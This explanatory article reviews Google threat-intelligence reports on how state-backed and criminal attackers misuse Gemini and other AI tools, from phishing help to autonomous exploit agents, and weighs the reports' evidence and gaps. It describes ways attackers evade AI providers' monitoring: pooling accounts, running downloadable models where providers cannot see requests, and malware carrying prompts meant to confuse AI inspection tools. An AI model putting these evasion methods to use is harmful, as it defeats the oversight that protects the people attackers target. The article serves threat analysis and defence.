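Attackers can hide how many requests they make by spreading them over many accounts. UNC5673, a China-linked group, used software that pools Google, Anthropic and OpenAI accounts. Another, UNC6201, tried to use a script that automatically registers premium AI accounts and immediately cancels them. GTIG recommends that AI companies look for network data linked to account-pooling services. This could reveal connections between accounts that aren't visible from any single account, but legitimate developers also use these services to manage several models, so using one doesn't prove bad intent.

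### When the text is not enough

In most of these cases, Google needed to know more than what the user had typed. Joyce says that understanding government-backed attackers and their campaigns can provide the context for recognising dangerous activity. GTIG makes a similar point about UNC2970, a North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters. UNC2970 researched technical jobs and salaries at defence and cybersecurity companies, as real recruiters do.

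Context can greatly reduce the number of innocent people flagged. Suppose 50,000 people ask Gemini how to manage accounts on a company network, and 10 of them are government hackers. A classifier that flags the question would catch all 10 along with 49,990 innocent people, so only one flag in 5,000 would be right. If technical signals instead pointed to 20 of the 50,000, including 8 of the hackers, Google would miss two hackers but have only 12 innocent people to rule out.

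A search that starts from good signals helps protect privacy because it exposes far fewer innocent conversations to analysts. But it depends on connecting chats with accounts and with activity elsewhere on Google's services, a connection that privacy critics want Google to remove.

Checking who owns an account can also point to the victim instead of the attacker. SecurityBrief, reporting on GTIG's September 2026 findings, describes an attacker who got into a victim's cloud environment with an exposed access token, turned on AI services there and sought more computing capacity.

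### What happens after detection

Google usually disables the attacker's accounts and projects. GTIG also passes what it has learned to Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, which uses it to strengthen the classifiers and the model. *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, a short Google statement from May 2026, lists the same three measures against abuse of Gemini: classifiers, protections within the model and disabling malicious accounts.

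After the case of the China-linked attacker who gave an innocent excuse, GTIG said that the changes were helping Gemini refuse "these types of attacks". It gave no refusal rates from before and after the changes, so it is hard to judge how much they helped. Training is also poorly suited to stopping requests like HONESTCUE's, because a model that learned to refuse them might also refuse many ordinary programmers, whereas disabling the attacker's project would affect only the attacker.

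In December 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) found attackers using the public sharing feature of Gemini and other chatbots to host instructions that tricked people into installing malware. GTIG worked with Google's advertising and Safe Browsing teams to block the content and limit its promotion. Because the attackers had made these chats public, finding them didn't require access to anyone's private conversations.

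Google also says that it works with law enforcement "when appropriate". GTIG uses the phrase in its January 2025 report and in later ones but gives no criteria for when a referral is appropriate. For the hacking groups in these cases, GTIG describes disabled accounts and technical changes but no arrests. Police may have few options when an attacker works for a foreign government.

Google's policy for emergencies is more specific. The company may give information to a government agency if it reasonably believes that doing so can prevent someone from dying or suffering serious physical harm. Its examples are bomb threats, school shootings, kidnappings, suicide prevention and missing persons cases. Google's *Requests for User Information FAQs* describe an emergency request as one in which an agency asks the company to disclose information voluntarily. The policy could therefore apply if police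 contacted Google about a Gemini user who was in danger or threatening others. But it does not require disclosure, and it would not normally cover a group stealing passwords or cryptocurrency.

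## What the six threat reports show, and what they leave out

GTIG published six reports on attackers' use of AI between January 2025 and November 2026. In the first, it found that AI made attackers faster but gave them no new abilities. In the last, it described a system that turned security updates into attacks without a person directing it. The difference between these findings doesn't show how misuse of Gemini changed, because GTIG studied only Gemini users at first and later included attackers using any AI tool.

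### January 2025: faster work, nothing new

For its first report, Google Threat Intelligence Group looked at how government-backed attackers used the Gemini web app. It found that hacking groups from more than 20 countries had used it, and that groups from Iran and China used it most. Iran backed more than ten of the groups, and APT42 alone accounted for over 30% of use by Iranian hacking groups. Iranian actors also accounted for three quarters of all use by information operations.

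These percentages are hard to interpret. GTIG doesn't say whether "use" means prompts, conversations or something else, and it gives no totals, so three quarters could be 30 conversations out of 40 or 30,000 out of 40,000. A group that asks Gemini to translate hundreds of emails would count for more than one that asks a single dangerous question. The figures cover only groups that GTIG already knew about, so Iran's large share may partly reflect how well Google tracks Iranian hackers.

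The attackers mostly asked for help with code, publicly known software flaws, translation and research on possible targets. Gemini helped with many ordinary tasks and tended to refuse openly malicious ones. GTIG concluded that AI let attackers "move faster and at higher volume" but was not yet a game-changer. It saw no sign of them developing new capabilities.

### November 2025: the dispute over AI malware

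Ten months later, GTIG announced a "new operational phase of AI abuse". Attackers, it said, were no longer using AI only to save time and had begun to deploy malware with AI built in. It listed five examples:

| Malware | Its connection with AI | Status according to GTIG |
|---|---|---|
| FRUITSHELL | Contains text meant to get past defenders' AI tools | Seen in operations |
| PROMPTFLUX | Asks Gemini to rewrite its code | Experimental |
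| PROMPTLOCK | Has a language model write scripts for ransomware | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Asks the Chinese model Qwen for commands that collect files | Seen in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Uses AI tools on the victim's computer to look for passwords and keys | Seen in operations |

PROMPTFLUX is the only one that GTIG describes as using Gemini, though it doesn't say whose AI tools QUIETVAULT used.

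Only two programs on the list had both been used by attackers and relied on AI for part of their work. FRUITSHELL doesn't use AI to attack anyone, since its prompts are there to confuse AI systems that inspect it. NYU Tandon researchers built PROMPTLOCK as a proof of concept, and the security company ESET at first mistook it for a real threat, according to the school's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*. Of the two programs that attackers had used with AI, PROMPTSTEAL is the more important. The Russian group APT28 used it against Ukraine, which was the first time GTIG had seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

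Critics quickly played down the threat. Ars Technica's *5 AI-developed malware families analyzed by Google fail to work* (2025) said the malware was also easy to detect. Assured Intelligence (2025) quoted two skeptical specialists. Tony Gee said that Gemini doesn't know how to evade antivirus software, so PROMPTFLUX "doesn't work". Martin Kraemer, of the security company KnowBe4, expected PROMPTLOCK and QUIETVAULT to have little or no effect on defenders for now. More than a third of leading scanners detected PROMPTLOCK, and more than half detected QUIETVAULT.

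The headline went too far. GTIG had seen three of the five in operations, so "fail to work" describes the whole group poorly. "AI-developed" also blurs the difference between malware that uses AI and malware that AI wrote. The detection rates are less reassuring than they sound, because nearly two thirds of the scanners may have missed PROMPTLOCK.

The critics were mostly right about PROMPTFLUX, and GTIG's own report supports them. GTIG called the program experimental and the technique "nascent". In the same report, GTIG wrote that one Chinese group's use of Gemini resembled the activity it had seen in January, which involved productivity gains rather than new capabilities. The disagreement was largely about whether a few early examples justified announcing a new phase.

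Later examples don't show that malware with a built-in chatbot had become a common way to attack people. HONESTCUE, which GTIG described in February 2026, was probably still a proof of concept. PROMPTSPY, covered in May, was more ambitious. It used Gemini to interpret a phone's screen and decide where to tap, but GTIG found no apps containing it in Google's app store. The more serious developments of 2026 came from attackers who gave AI systems ordinary hacking tools and let them run on their own.

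### 2026: from assistants to agents

An AI agent is a system that plans a task and carries out the steps itself. In February, GTIG saw growing interest in agents among attackers, but found no evidence that they were using the autonomous agents advertised on criminal forums. It still hadn't seen government-backed hackers or information operations achieve a breakthrough, although it now called language models "essential tools" for their research and phishing. One Chinese group, UNC795, used Gemini several days a week to fix code and do research. Gemini refused the group's requests to create things that broke Google's rules.

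The May report described the first zero-day exploit that GTIG believed someone had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. This one let an attacker who already had a valid password get past the second login check in a popular administration tool. Criminals planned to use it in a mass attack. GTIG alerted the tool's maker and thinks it may have prevented the attack. GTIG did not believe the criminals had used Gemini.

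GTIG had "high confidence" that AI had helped both to find the flaw and to exploit it. Its main evidence was the style of the code, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. That style is good evidence that a model wrote the code but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model for help with the script. GTIG adds that language models are good at spotting this type of logical mistake, which makes its conclusion plausible but doesn't prove it.

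By September, attackers were handing much more of their work to agents. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and built a group of agents there. The agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours and handled errors without an operator. CyberInsider reports that GTIG also found a server with a dashboard for organising and checking more than 23,800 stolen secrets, such as passwords and access keys. GTIG considered the six-hour campaign's speed and independence new, but not its hacking techniques.

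In a less successful attempt, a suspected Chinese espionage group used Gemini to design a system that would carry out the early steps of an intrusion by itself. The group tried to build the system but did not succeed.

GTIG said in September that it had not yet seen fully autonomous attacks in the wild. SiliconANGLE applies this finding to autonomous attack pipelines in general, while CyberInsider applies it to systems that find and exploit zero-days from start to finish. How much changed in November depends on which account is right.

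### The attack without an operator

In November, GTIG described a system called exploit_agent, which it had found on a server that the operator had left exposed. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that the system continuously compared the code of popular web applications before and after each security update. The differences can reveal what the update fixed. The system then wrote an exploit and ran it, presumably to reach victims who hadn't installed the update yet.

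Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, writes that no human was in the loop at any stage of the intrusion. GTIG's own claim is narrower. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, quotes GTIG as saying that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities without a human in the loop "for the first time". Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote the report, gave a similar description in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), covering the attack only up to the point where the attacker gains access to an organisation.

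The server also held stolen data and scripts for exploring victims' networks and keeping access to them after a break-in, but this doesn't show that the agents did all of that work alone. A person had to set up the system and give it access to several AI models. A comment in its settings called it a "pilot". Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, points out that Google didn't say how many organisations the system had broken into.

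The system also worked from published updates, so it targeted flaws that the software's makers had already fixed. If CyberInsider reported the September finding correctly, the November case doesn't contradict it, because nobody had yet been seen running an autonomous system that discovers and exploits zero-days. But an organisation that takes a week to install updates could still be attacked through the flaws they fix.

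Evidence from outside Google also supports GTIG's claim that agents had become a practical threat, which makes the exploit_agent case harder to dismiss as a curiosity. In late August, attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks on the internet, tracked a campaign that began four days after the flaws became public and hit hundreds of organisations. The attackers are believed to have used language models to build their exploits. In one case they gained control of a victim's network within minutes, according to Riley. The FBI also warned on 13 November that since at least August, attackers had been using ARTEX, an AI tool made for testing an organisation's security, against targets in finance, healthcare, government and other sectors.

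The criticism that AI attacks are easy to detect is still partly true. GTIG says the new tools "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that help defenders notice them. But detection is less useful if the attacker finishes before anyone responds. The programs that critics judged in 2025 did little harm even when nobody caught them, whereas by late 2026 an attack could succeed despite being easy to detect.

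Some of the statistics in the November coverage are weaker evidence. Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. AI may have contributed to the increase, but the count includes attacks made without it, and one month can be unusual. The number of exploits in circulation is also a poor guide to danger. After the makers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written many of them.

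Google's view of the attackers' methods changed least. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, told Matthews that most attackers were still going after known, unfixed problems, "just with much greater speed and scale". That is close to Google's conclusion in January 2025. Google's announcement of the report, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), gives a more dramatic impression, but the two are compatible, because an old method can become much more dangerous when a machine can repeat it all day.

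### Why the reports can't show a trend for Gemini

GTIG changed what it studied after the first report. It based the November 2025 findings on the "broader threat landscape". In May 2026 it combined evidence from Gemini with its own research and investigations by Mandiant, the Google unit that companies hire after a security breach. It says the September and November reports cover both Gemini and other companies' tools.

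A longer list of cases doesn't mean that more people misused Gemini. Suppose GTIG found 20 cases in one period, all involving Gemini, and 40 in the next, of which 15 involved Gemini. The total would have doubled while the number involving Gemini fell by a quarter. Actual misuse of Gemini might not have fallen, because analysts could have spent less time looking at Gemini in the second period.

The most alarming cases provide little evidence about Gemini. GTIG thinks the criminals behind the May zero-day used something other than Gemini, and the news reports on exploit_agent don't name the models it was connected to. Gemini's part in influence campaigns may have grown more. In February and May, GTIG said it had not found in circulation the articles and other material that the groups behind them made with Gemini. In November, according to Riley, GTIG described a contractor using the Gemini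 API to help build a platform designed to run more than 100,000 social media accounts. This is much more ambitious than translating propaganda, though the platform may never have run that many accounts.

GTIG's main findings also leave out how many accounts Google closed, how many chats its analysts read, how often they suspected an innocent person, and how long attackers used Gemini before anyone noticed. Without these numbers, readers can't judge how well Google's monitoring works. Google could fill a report with caught attackers whether it catches nearly all of them or very few. A count of closed accounts alone wouldn't show which, because one attacker can open hundreds of accounts.

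Google has collected more data than these case studies suggest. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, drew on GTIG's records of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. The researchers used them to choose seven typical attack patterns, then looked for the steps that AI could make cheaper or easier. This is a useful way to decide which abilities to test in a new model, since it starts from what attackers try to do. GTIG also had enough cases to publish at least some basic totals. But the same attacker may have made many of the attempts, and the figure doesn't show how many succeeded or how many GTIG missed. Since the records came from GTIG, the paper doesn't independently confirm GTIG's findings either.

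Google sells security services, which gives it a commercial reason to make the threat sound serious, and it sells Gemini, which gives it a reason to make Gemini's safeguards sound effective. Its November announcement promotes one of its security services, Google AI Threat Defense, alongside the warning about autonomous attacks. GTIG has published cases that embarrass Google, including ones in which Gemini gave attackers useful help, so there is no good reason to think it invents or hides cases on a large scale. Its choice of examples and headlines deserves more caution than the technical details, which other security companies can sometimes check.

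Google's reports can only include attackers it has noticed, so their biggest gap would remain even if Google published everything it knew. Some of the best evidence came from attackers' mistakes. The operators of exploit_agent and those of the dashboard of stolen secrets both left their servers exposed. More careful attackers are probably underrepresented, and others may avoid Google's models. SiliconANGLE reports that GTIG suspects UNC6508, a group linked to China, of running freely downloadable models inside cloud systems it had broken into, where AI companies can't monitor its requests. If more groups do this, Google could see less misuse of Gemini even if the number of attacks doesn't fall.
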